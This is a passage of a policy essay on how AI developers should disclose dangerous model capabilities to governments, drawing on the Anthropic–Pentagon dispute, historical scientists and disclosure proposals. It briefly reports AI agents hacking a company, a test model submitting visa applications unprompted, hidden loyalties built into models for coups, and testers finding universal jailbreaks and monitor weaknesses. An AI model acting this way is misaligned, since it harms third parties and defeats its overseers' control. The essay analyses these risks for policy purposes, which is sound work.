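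Biology tests are easier to report safely. To find out whether a model helps novices, testers give the same task to people with and without it and compare the results. Anthropic published one such comparison for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25% on average, against 63% for those who also had the model. These numbers show an official that the model helps a great deal, without giving anyone the information to make a weapon. They don't show whether the task was realistic, but a few cleared experts could check that by reading the plans at the company's office. This kind of danger also can't be patched, so the developer would have to test and report again with each new model. The lab with the pathogen has a harder problem, because its discovery is a set of designs and a vaccine team may need some of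 them.

A mathematical attack on encryption is the hardest capability to report without helping attackers, because just knowing that one exists helps them. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a shortcut against some method exists, and that its mathematicians would find an existing shortcut half the time. Its chance of success is 2.5%, and it may well spend its money elsewhere. If it learns that a shortcut exists, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a warning can start a search without revealing any mathematics. Telling defenders which algorithms to replace narrows the search further, as outsiders showed in December when they combed the NSA's guidance for clues.

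The developer can still keep the method secret while proving that it works. If the attack is practical, officials can generate a test key and ask the developer to break it. If breaking a full-size key would take too much computing power, the developer can break smaller keys faster than any published method can. This is weaker evidence, because an attack that works on small keys may not scale up. To be sure, officials would need mathematicians with security clearances to read the proof.

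| Report | What defenders need in order to act | What the developer can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | For the maintainers, the affected versions, the location of the fault and a way to reproduce it; for officials, its severity, the systems at risk and the date of the patch | A finished attack tool, and the details from anyone who does not maintain the software |
| A test showing that a model helps novices with biology | The size of the effect, who took part, what help the comparison group had, the broad stage of work the model helped with, and whether its safeguards were on | The participants' plans, the model's answers and the prompts |
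| A mathematical attack on encryption | The affected algorithms and key lengths, a rough estimate of the cost of an attack, how urgent replacement is, and which alternatives appear safe | The mathematics, the code and the model that found it |

### Whether refusal amounts to a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made a milder version of this complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

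Defenders of refusal reply that any supplier may decline a contract. A refusal normally doesn't stop a policy, as a veto would, because the customer can go to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were calling small AI companies within weeks of the break. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The military lost time and perhaps some quality, but Anthropic did not decide what the military could do.

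This reply fails if there is only one supplier, because that supplier's refusal then decides the policy. The government may have been close to having only one supplier in the case of Mythos. The Northern District of California ruling notes that officials kept talking to a company they had labelled a security risk about how to use the model, and cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

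Even the president's power to impose defence contracts might not overcome such a refusal. The Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act generally let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold the military a version of Claude without the two limits. No court has ruled on that argument. The FBI's experience with Apple is also a reason to check before concluding that only one company can help.

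A sole supplier should at least have a better reason for refusing than a company with ten competitors, and Congress should be able to overrule its refusal. Anthropic's argument about reliability would still be a good reason, because an unreliable weapon is unsafe even if the government has no alternative. Its argument about surveillance would be weaker if Congress had debated and expressly approved the use.

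Several suppliers refusing together can have the same effect as a single supplier refusing. OpenAI says other leading labs generally share its red lines. If each lab reached that view separately, the government should probably take the objection seriously, since each could have made money by agreeing to the uses it refused. If the labs had promised one another to refuse, they would be much closer to making policy as a group.

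The comparison with an ordinary supplier also fails when the refusal comes after delivery, because an army can plan around a company that refuses in advance but not around a model that stops working during an operation. Katsas raised this concern about Claude at the May hearing, saying "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer can address much of this concern by telling the government beforehand what the model will refuse and letting officials test it. Disclosure and testing would also protect defenders. The model that refused some of the CDC's requests was refusing a health agency, the kind of user the pathogen lab would least want its safeguards to obstruct.

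Punishing companies for refusing could also discourage them from warning the government about dangerous capabilities. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic still briefed officials on Mythos within weeks of the designation, and told them about the encryption weaknesses while its lawsuits continued. But a less willing company might keep quiet about a capability to avoid a demand to use it. A government that wants early warnings therefore has a practical reason to tolerate some refusals, even ones it thinks are wrong.

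## The case for withholding from a government likely to misuse it

A lab that reports a dangerous capability but refuses to help use it has still told the government that the capability exists, which is all some governments need to pursue it. Officials who learn that a model can design a more transmissible virus can seize the model, hire the people who built it, or start their own programme knowing that it can succeed. A lab that expects its government to do any of this may decide not to report the capability.

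That decision follows the ordinary principle that nobody should supply the means for a terrible crime they have good reason to expect, even if the criminal is the state. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a pesticide the SS used to murder prisoners in concentration camps. The court's legal adviser told it to be sure that the accused had known the gas was used to kill people. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death.

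Withholding from one's own government can therefore be a duty, at least when a supplier knows that the government will use the product to kill innocent people. The pathogen designs are similar to the gas in that they are most of what a weapons programme would need. But an AI developer will rarely know what officials will do. It will have a suspicion, and will have to decide whether it is strong enough to justify leaving the public without a warning.

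### Bridgman, Wiener and Rotblat

Three scientists of the 1930s and 1940s are natural models for a developer in this position, although none of them hid a discovery from his own government.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under extreme pressure, announced in February 1939 that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He wrote that these states "have commandeered the scientific activities of their citizens", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Percy Bridgman Bans Fascists in Fiery Manifesto*. A visiting German physicist, however decent, might have to hand over whatever he learned. According to Salem Press, Bridgman wanted to make it harder for such states to misuse science and to give individuals like himself a way to express their abhorrence. *Intolerance*, an editorial in the Crimson, Harvard's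 student newspaper, predicted that if other scientists followed him, the effect would be the opposite of what he wanted.

Bridgman withheld knowledge from foreign governments but helped his own, measuring for the Manhattan Project how uranium and plutonium compress. The physicists who kept their results on nuclear fission out of print at about the same time likewise shared them with their own governments. Bridgman's reasoning would apply to a scientist's own government only if that government had become one that commandeers science for its own purposes. A developer under such a government could not count on being able to refuse later, which is a reason not to disclose a dangerous capability in the first place.

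Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came closer to refusing his own government. A guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for a government committee during the war. Wiener refused and published his reply in *The Atlantic* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He argued that, as the world then stood, spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener cancelled a symposium talk the same month because the military was paying for the event.

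The refusal did little to hinder the missile project, because the government owned the paper and could supply a copy. Wiener admitted that he was protesting only "pro forma". He went further by saying that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists", which would keep new knowledge from everyone, including his own government. But because he said this in a national magazine, officials knew that he might be holding something back and could ask him about it.

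Wiener was also wrong about missiles. He wrote that their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and that they gave Americans no protection. By 1954 the US Army was placing guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers. Wiener was an expert in the mathematics, but that did not help him foresee how the military would use it. A developer makes the same kind of forecast when it keeps a secret because of what officials would do with it.

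Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would get the weapon first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year Rotblat could see that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers then produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official reason was that he was worried about his wife.

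Rotblat withheld only his labour from the American and British governments, which kept everything he had already given them. Officials kept his reason for leaving secret from his colleagues. The project tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. Scientists who stayed could at least argue with officials about how to use the bomb, as the Franck Report did in June 1945.

### Heisenberg and Hitler's bomb

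Werner Heisenberg is the famous example of a scientist who supposedly hid a weapon from his own government. He was the most prominent physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project, which never produced a bomb. The journalist Robert Jungk suggested in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) that German physicists had followed their consciences and tried to keep the bomb from Hitler, while their colleagues in the democracies built one. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had killed the project by stressing the difficulties to officials and keeping what he knew to himself.

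The evidence for this is poor, but if it were true, it would be the strongest example of justified silence, because hardly anyone thinks Hitler was entitled to know how to make an atomic bomb.

The Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* gives their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, suggested that evening that they had failed because all the physicists had opposed the bomb "on principle". Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, answered that he did not believe this but was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge said privately that it might be true of Weizsäcker but was absurd to say of the whole group. He recalled a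 meeting in September 1939 at which one senior physicist after another had insisted that the work must be done.

Heisenberg's own remarks were mixed. He said he had been glad at the bottom of his heart to be working on a reactor. He also said that in the spring of 1942 the group would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers, and that the state trusted its scientists so little that they would have struggled to get a bomb project approved even if they had wanted one. In none of these remarks did he describe hiding a workable plan. In the 2024 history *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker describes the scientists, led by Weizsäcker, putting together a "legend" about their motives during the conversations at Farm Hall.

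Heisenberg claimed less credit than his admirers gave him. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he explained that by 1941 he and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible but would take an enormous effort. This gave them influence, because they could truthfully tell officials either that a bomb would probably come too late or that it might come in time with an all-out effort. He added that he did not want anyone to think he had belonged to the resistance.

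Heisenberg also gave Jungk his account of visiting the physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. He remembered asking whether physicists everywhere might agree not to work on atomic bombs. Bohr was amazed when he read this. His *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, an unsent draft letter, recalls that Heisenberg spoke vaguely but left him with the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* dates the draft to late 1957 or early 1958 and advises caution about all the released papers, which date from at least sixteen years after the meeting. Gottstein (2006), in *New Insights?*, defends Heisenberg and argues that the two men's accounts do not contradict each other.

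Historians now mostly explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb without appealing to Heisenberg's conscience. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's history in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, cites low priority, limited resources, poor coordination, infighting and Allied attacks, and says the Germans came nowhere close to a weapon. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, go further and say there was no work on a bomb at all. Scholars still disagree about how well Heisenberg understood bomb physics. Jungk himself wrote in 1990 that his respect for the physicists had led him to spread a myth.

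Heisenberg did not keep the possibility of a fission weapon secret. The chemist Paul Harteck had written to the German war ministry in April 1939 that fission might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use. That December, Heisenberg reported to the army that uranium enriched in its rarer isotope could make one. At most, he withheld enthusiasm, some effort and perhaps a more hopeful estimate from officials who already knew that such an explosive might be possible.

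Any private reluctance among the Germans also did nothing to slow the Allies, who could not see it. Walker thinks the Americans would not have had a bomb in the summer of 1945 if there had been no fear of a German one. Reed suggests that if Heisenberg had sent word through Bohr that the Germans were not building a bomb, the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked harder. Similarly, if a developer quietly keeps a capability from its own government, other governments have no reason to believe that the developer's government lacks it, and may race to match it anyway.

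### A head of state with the only access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a danger that could arise in a working democracy. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of the security forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

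The paper argues that AI systems more capable than people could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A few officials or executives could keep sole access to a model that surpassed any human at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they were ready to take over.

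A developer could make a coup easier by following the most obvious rule of loyalty, which is to tell the government first and tell nobody else. Suppose a lab reports only to the president's office that its new model can break into almost any network, and supplies a version that refuses nothing. The president's staff could use it to read opponents' messages and look for material to blackmail judges. Congress and the courts would not know the tool existed, so they would not think to ask who was using it.

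The paper's recommendations would restrict some disclosures and widen others. It recommends preventing any small group from having sole access to the most powerful systems, and keeping versions without safeguards away from people not authorized to use them. Developers would also forbid help with coups, both in the rules their models follow and in their contracts with governments. The paper also recommends that developers share more information about what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company is using its computing power. It further recommends giving several independent parties access to the capabilities themselves, and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

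On this view, the NSA's reported request for a "first look" at code-breaking discoveries would presumably be worrying unless someone outside the executive could find out what the agency did with them. The same goes for the temporary advantage that Mark Zuckerberg thinks the government might need.

The paper's argument justifies keeping a capability from one office while telling others, or refusing to hand over a model on exclusive terms. It does not justify telling nobody. The paper counts executives among the people who might misuse exclusive access, and a lab that hides a capability from everyone else has that access.

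Models such as GPT-6 Astra can already do some of the hacking, but no government can yet run its army and ministries without people, who can refuse to take part. For now, abuses that need only a few willing staff, such as spying on opponents, are therefore more likely.

### Weighing misuse against defence

A developer that fears misuse still has to compare it with the harm that a warning would prevent. Suppose one lab has found a capability and someone else will find it in *T* months. If the lab tells its government now, officials will misuse the capability with probability *p*, and that misuse would do harm *H* each month. Telling them also lets defenders start early. Each month of early work prevents harm *D*, which includes any later harm that unready defences would have allowed.

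Over the whole period, silence avoids expected harm of *p* × *H* × *T* and gives up defence worth *D* × *T*. Because *T* appears on both sides, it cancels, and silence is better only if

*p* × *H* > *D*.

So a longer head start makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better. The table uses invented numbers to apply the test to the lab with the pathogen under two governments. The second government is more dangerous and also more secretive, so fewer defenders would hear the warning.

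| | A mostly lawful government | A government with a secret weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that officials misuse the finding | 2% | 40% |
| Deaths a month if they do | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a month from misuse | 20 | 400 |
| Deaths a month that early defence prevents | 100 | 50 |
| Better choice | Tell | Withhold |
| Lives saved by that choice over six months | 480 | 2,100 |

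The decision depends heavily on how likely the lab thinks its government is to misuse the capability. Under the first government, silence becomes the better choice once the chance of misuse passes 10%. If executives who disliked the president put the chance at 15% when it was really 2%, they would keep quiet, and 80 more people a month would die.

The test's most serious fault is that it treats disclosure as all or nothing. Suppose the lab told the second government that the danger existed but kept the designs. Officials without the designs might have only a 3% chance of misusing the finding, for an expected 30 deaths a month, while defenders could still prevent 40. A limited warning would then be slightly better than silence, even though full disclosure would be far worse. A developer should therefore run the comparison separately for the existence of the capability, the evidence, the method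 and access to the model. Sharing the method will usually fail the test first, because it helps attackers the most and often helps defenders little.

It also assumes that the harm from misuse stops mattering once someone else finds the capability. That is roughly true of a software flaw that everyone then patches, but not of a coup, because a president who used a six-month advantage to take permanent control would still be in power after the advantage was gone. For a capability that could help someone do this, *H* has to include years of dictatorship, and even a small *p* may be too large.

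The government may already know what a developer is withholding. If the NSA found the encryption weaknesses years ago, as it may have, keeping them from the NSA would have prevented no misuse. Reporting them to the agency might still do some good, because an agency that knows others have found its secret has less reason to keep it and more reason to warn people.

Concealment can also fail and cause the outcome the developer fears. If the secret came out and the government responded by taking over the lab, the government would have the method, the staff and the computers.

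Finally, the test counts all deaths alike. Many people think giving a killer his weapon is worse than failing to prevent as many deaths from a natural outbreak, and the Hamburg court punished Tesch for supplying gas. People who hold this view would give *H* more weight than *D*. But a lab that has created a dangerous model and hidden it can hardly claim to be a bystander if someone else's copy of the same work leads to an outbreak.

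### Refusing in secret

Federal law seldom orders American developers to report what they find, so most can stay silent about a dangerous capability without disobeying the government. They need a justification for disobeying once an official asks a direct question or serves a subpoena, because from then on they can keep the secret only by refusing an order, lying or destroying records.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses the term conscientious refusal for disobeying a more or less direct legal order for reasons of conscience. His examples include pacifists who refuse military service and Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag. Unlike someone engaged in civil disobedience, a person who refuses in this way need not appeal to the public or try to change the law. Rawls also thinks a soldier may refuse an order that he reasonably believes plainly violates the principles governing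 the conduct of war. An engineer ordered to help make a germ weapon, which an international treaty has banned since 1975, would have much the same justification for refusing.

Rawls assumes that the authorities know about the refusal. They can then argue with the person refusing or take the matter to court. Someone who refuses openly also shows sincerity by accepting the consequences. Apple refused openly over the locked iPhone, and Anthropic did so with the Pentagon.

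But a developer can openly withhold only some of what it knows. The pathogen lab can say that it will not supply the designs, admit testers or permit a military use, but it cannot openly refuse to reveal that the capability exists, because the refusal would reveal it. Disobedience on that point has to be covert, and Rawls has a separate name for covert disobedience, conscientious evasion. His example is secretly breaking a law that required people to return fugitive slaves. He plainly does not think evasion is always wrong, but he says little about when it is right.

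In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that the duties people usually cite as reasons to obey the law, such as Rawls's duty to support justice and the duty to rescue people in danger, can also require them to break it. She defends some covert or evasive disobedience, including secretly helping people whom an unjust law puts in danger. She also argues that resisters should respect other people's basic interests and look for the least harmful way to achieve their aim.

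The pathogen lab would have trouble staying within these limits. Its secrecy would leave the whole population unprepared if a terrorist group found the same designs, whereas the people who hid fugitive slaves risked their own freedom without exposing their neighbours to a comparable danger. A warning that left out the designs would usually do less harm than complete silence, so a lab following Delmas's limits would have reason to give one.

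The arguments for withholding are much stronger for a capability used mainly for repression. For example, a government that imprisons its critics could use a model that identifies anonymous political writers by their style. Warning the government early would prevent almost no harm, because the government is the attacker. The writers would need the warning, and the developer could protect them by telling them how to disguise their style, or by telling foreign human rights groups. Hiding the capability from the police would be about as easy to defend as hiding the writers.

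Delmas's argument for secrecy is also stronger in a dictatorship. Heisenberg told Jungk that anyone who publicly criticised such a regime was either harmless enough to ignore or would be in a concentration camp within days, where even his death would stay unknown. He thought only people who appeared to go along could really resist, and gave the example of Wilhelm Canaris, Hitler's head of military intelligence. Heisenberg had a personal stake in this argument, since he had appeared to go along himself, but he was surely right that open refusal achieves little where nobody is allowed to report it and no court will hear the case.

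American developers in 2026 can still refuse their government openly. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in public, fought the government's response in court and kept talking to officials throughout. While that remains possible, a developer that chooses secrecy needs to explain why an open refusal would not have been enough. That would be much easier to explain if courts stopped hearing such cases, or if officials took whatever a company declined to provide.

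### When every developer distrusts its government

A rule that allows companies to keep secrets from bad governments gives every company a reason to decide that its government is bad. Its executives may have voted for the other party. They may also want to avoid inspectors, or to launch a product before anyone can object, and they could cite conscience to hide these motives. Even if every lab applied the rule sincerely, some would hide their discoveries from one president and others from the next, and no administration would know everything the industry could do.

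The worry that people will distrust their government too readily has less historical support than one might expect. Rotblat recalled that most of the scientists at Los Alamos had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let others decide how to use it. Even among the minority he credited with a social conscience, some stayed because they were curious or hoped to end the war with Japan sooner. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Scientists who work for a state seem much more likely to trust it too much than too little. Companies may be different, because they can profit from keeping a secret, while a scientist who refuses to take part usually loses by it. A developer therefore probably deserves more credit for withholding a model if it gives something up to do so, for instance by also ceasing to sell and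 develop that model.

The risk of wrongly withholding a discovery is also smaller when several labs have made it. If each of two labs had a 20% chance of wrongly judging the government unfit, and they judged independently, both would stay silent only 4% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses separately, so neither alone could have kept them from the NSA. If only one lab knows, no other lab can correct its mistake, so it should want much better evidence before it stays silent.

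The evidence should be something that a person with different politics could check, such as officials defying court orders, a cancelled election or proof of a banned weapons programme. A belief that the president is reckless would not be enough. Before it has found anything, a developer could also publish the conditions under which it would stop reporting, so that it could not invent them later to justify keeping a particular secret. And the evidence should concern the people who would receive the report. If the army has a germ weapons programme, for example, a developer has good reason to keep pathogen designs from the army, but little reason not to warn a health agency that has no part in the programme.

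## The case for telling several bodies at once

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the Manhattan Project, tried to persuade the British and American leaders to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. He expected the Soviet Union to find out eventually, and thought that if its allies had hidden the bomb from it, it would distrust them and race to build its own. He thought an early warning might still lead to joint control, and would reveal that the project existed but not how to make a bomb.

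Winston Churchill dismissed the idea in May. Franklin Roosevelt seemed more receptive in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Soviet intelligence was already getting reports from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, so the secrecy hid much less from Stalin than the two leaders supposed.

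After both sides had the bomb, Bohr tried again with his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that anyone defending barriers to information had to weigh them against the trust that openness would create, and that only "full mutual openness" could guarantee common security. The timing was terrible, because Fuchs had confessed to spying in January, President Truman had announced a hydrogen bomb programme a week later, and the Korean War began about two weeks after the letter.

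Bohr was also asking much more of a closed society than of an open one. The Soviet Union had already refused an American plan for international control in 1946, fearing that it would preserve the American monopoly. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood openness would be out of character for the Soviets. This was why Bohr had wanted to consult them early, while they were still allies. According to Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, the letter first appeared in Russian that year, 35 years after the original.

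Bohr worried about secrecy between states, but part of his reasoning applies to a developer deciding whom to tell. The sole holder of a dangerous secret can use it before anyone else can respond. If only the developer knows about a capability, it can ignore the capability to protect a launch. If it tells only a security agency, the agency can keep the capability secret and exploit it.

Telling several bodies at once makes it harder for a government to misuse a dangerous capability or to neglect defenses against it. Suppose a lab has designs for a pathogen and tells a health agency as well as the army. If the agency starts work on a vaccine, the designs become less useful as a weapon. If a committee of Congress knows too, it can ask why nobody has started on the vaccine.

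### How a report would travel

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a detailed system for telling several bodies at once in 2024. They adapted it from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw first tells the vendor or a coordinator privately, so the vendor can prepare a patch before the public hears.

Under the plan, a report starts with a finder, who may be the developer, an outside evaluator such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder tells a coordinator, the clearinghouse, which judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders. For a biological weapon, the defenders might be the Department of Health and Human Services and the companies that synthesise DNA. For a model escaping human control, the main defender might be the developer, because it can shut the model down.

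O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary AI company that discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company reports this to the coordinator, which tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several industries and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

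This scenario is optimistic, since it assumes that every agency does its job and that the enemy takes a year to catch up. The officials who receive the report also all work for the executive branch, so the process should stop one office from losing or ignoring a warning but would do much less to stop a president from burying or exploiting it. O'Brien and colleagues do suggest that the government give other countries credible signals that it will not turn the capability into a weapon. They also intend the coordinator as a minimum, so companies could still tell one another and whistleblowers could still use other routes.

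The plan responds to four gaps that they found in the American system in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous capabilities were not robust, and experts had not agreed on which capabilities were dangerous.
- **Reporting.** Companies and other finders had several reasons not to tell the government.
- **Coordination.** Problems with the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order limited what the government could do with the information.
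- **Defence.** For some dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own, no agency was clearly responsible.

The clearinghouse mainly addresses the middle two problems. O'Brien and colleagues assume that tests will improve rather than trying to solve the first. If tests don't improve, the clearinghouse will pass on false alarms and miss real dangers.

### Models that stay inside the company

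A broader proposal the same year, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, called for developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, partly so that policymakers could write better-targeted rules. Regular reports could give several groups some understanding of a lab's models before an emergency, when there may be little time to explain them.

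Outsiders know least about models a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes questions about models that do sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research. The questions include how long the models run without human steering and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also disclose roughly how many employees can use the models, how senior those employees are, and whether the models are much better than public ones at dangerous tasks such as hacking. The answers would help outsiders notice if a few executives had sole access to an unusually powerful system.

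Both regulators and trusted outside experts would get the sensitive answers, and some information could become public after a short delay. The paper suggests new reports of test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

The paper also gives some evidence that extra recipients find things the developer missed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute unpublished versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In each case, the companies had invited the testers, who could examine only what they were shown.

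### What governments have adopted since 2024

Governments have adopted only parts of these proposals. The reporting duty created under Biden is gone, and the federal clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, collects reports of software flaws, not of what models can do. The EU and California have civilian offices that receive some reports on capabilities.

The White House moved closer to a general reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. *Trump names four officials to lead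 his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. The demand would probably not cover the pathogen lab, because it applies to incidents and the lab's model has only shown a dangerous capability in a test.

The task force put Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, in charge of building the reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). He has also vowed to use export controls and other powers against labs that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*). O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and to give companies legal clarity about reporting. A lab that mainly fears military use of its discovery would struggle to see a system built by the Defense Department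 as neutral.

The gap in defence also seems to remain. At its first official meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has until mid-February to work out how the government should handle AI.

### Comparing the recipients

A congressional committee can check what an agency did with a warning only if it knows about the warning. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress were still demanding urgent action to find out what had happened.

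The main risk of telling Congress is leaks, which the law does little to deter. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in their legislative work. At a subcommittee meeting in 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put them in the public record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that he did not have to answer for this in court. A committee should therefore hear about the pathogen and see evidence that the danger is real, but it does not need the designs.

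Courts are a poor choice to receive the first warning because the pathogen lab cannot simply file one with a judge. The lab could go to court, however, if an agency tried to seize its designs.

Rival labs can be among the most useful bodies to warn, since their own models may be weeks away from the same capability without their knowing it. A warning lets them test for it and tighten their security. But they also learn from the warning that the capability is achievable, and some might try to copy it. They need to know which dangerous capability to test for, but little about how the first model acquired it.

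The table gives rough ratings for the United States.

| Recipient | Power to defend | Power to misuse | Risk of leaks | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian clearinghouse | Moderate; it can alert the right defenders but fix little itself | Low, unless it passes reports to agencies that attack | Moderate, because many offices receive its reports | Congress, inspectors general and the courts |
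| Security agency | High for government networks and technical problems | High | Fairly low, though foreign spies target it | Mostly secret, through the intelligence committees |
| Congressional committee | Indirect, through laws, money and questions | Low | High | Voters and the press |
| Court | Low, unless there is a lawsuit | Very low | Low | Higher courts |
| Allied testing institute | Moderate; it can repeat the tests and warn its own government | Low itself, but high if it tells its security services | Moderate | Its own parliament, but not American voters |
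| Rival lab | High for its own models | High, if it copies the capability | Fairly high, because staff change employers | Little beyond contracts and general law |

A clearinghouse and a congressional committee are probably the best pair to tell about most discoveries, because the clearinghouse can warn defenders and the committee can find out whether the defenders acted. Some problems also need a security agency's expertise. Without the NSA's mathematicians, few civilian offices could have judged the encryption weaknesses, but a second recipient could have asked what else the agency meant to do with them.

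### Telling an ally

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government pass warnings about a capability to other countries it might affect, for instance through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This leaves the decision to officials, who may want to keep an advantage over their allies, whereas a developer could tell the allies itself.

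*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either. The likely reason emerged on October 11, when the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). If the Telegraph is right, a US developer may now give Britain early access without defying Washington.

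Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished federal framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. No published rule forbids it, but a company that has joined the framework may have accepted terms that outsiders cannot see, and the administration could repeat its request. The safest course for a developer is to ask for a written answer before giving a foreign government access.

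The framework concerns access to models. Other laws limit what a company may say about them, and whether those laws apply depends mostly on how much detail the company gives. American export rules restrict technology for hacking tools but make an exception for vulnerability disclosure, which covers reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw. They also restrict technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, so the pathogen lab might need a licence to send its designs even to London. If the government had classified a finding made under one of its contracts, sharing it with a foreign state without permission could be a serious crime. A general warning that a model can design dangerous viruses is much less likely to break any of these rules.

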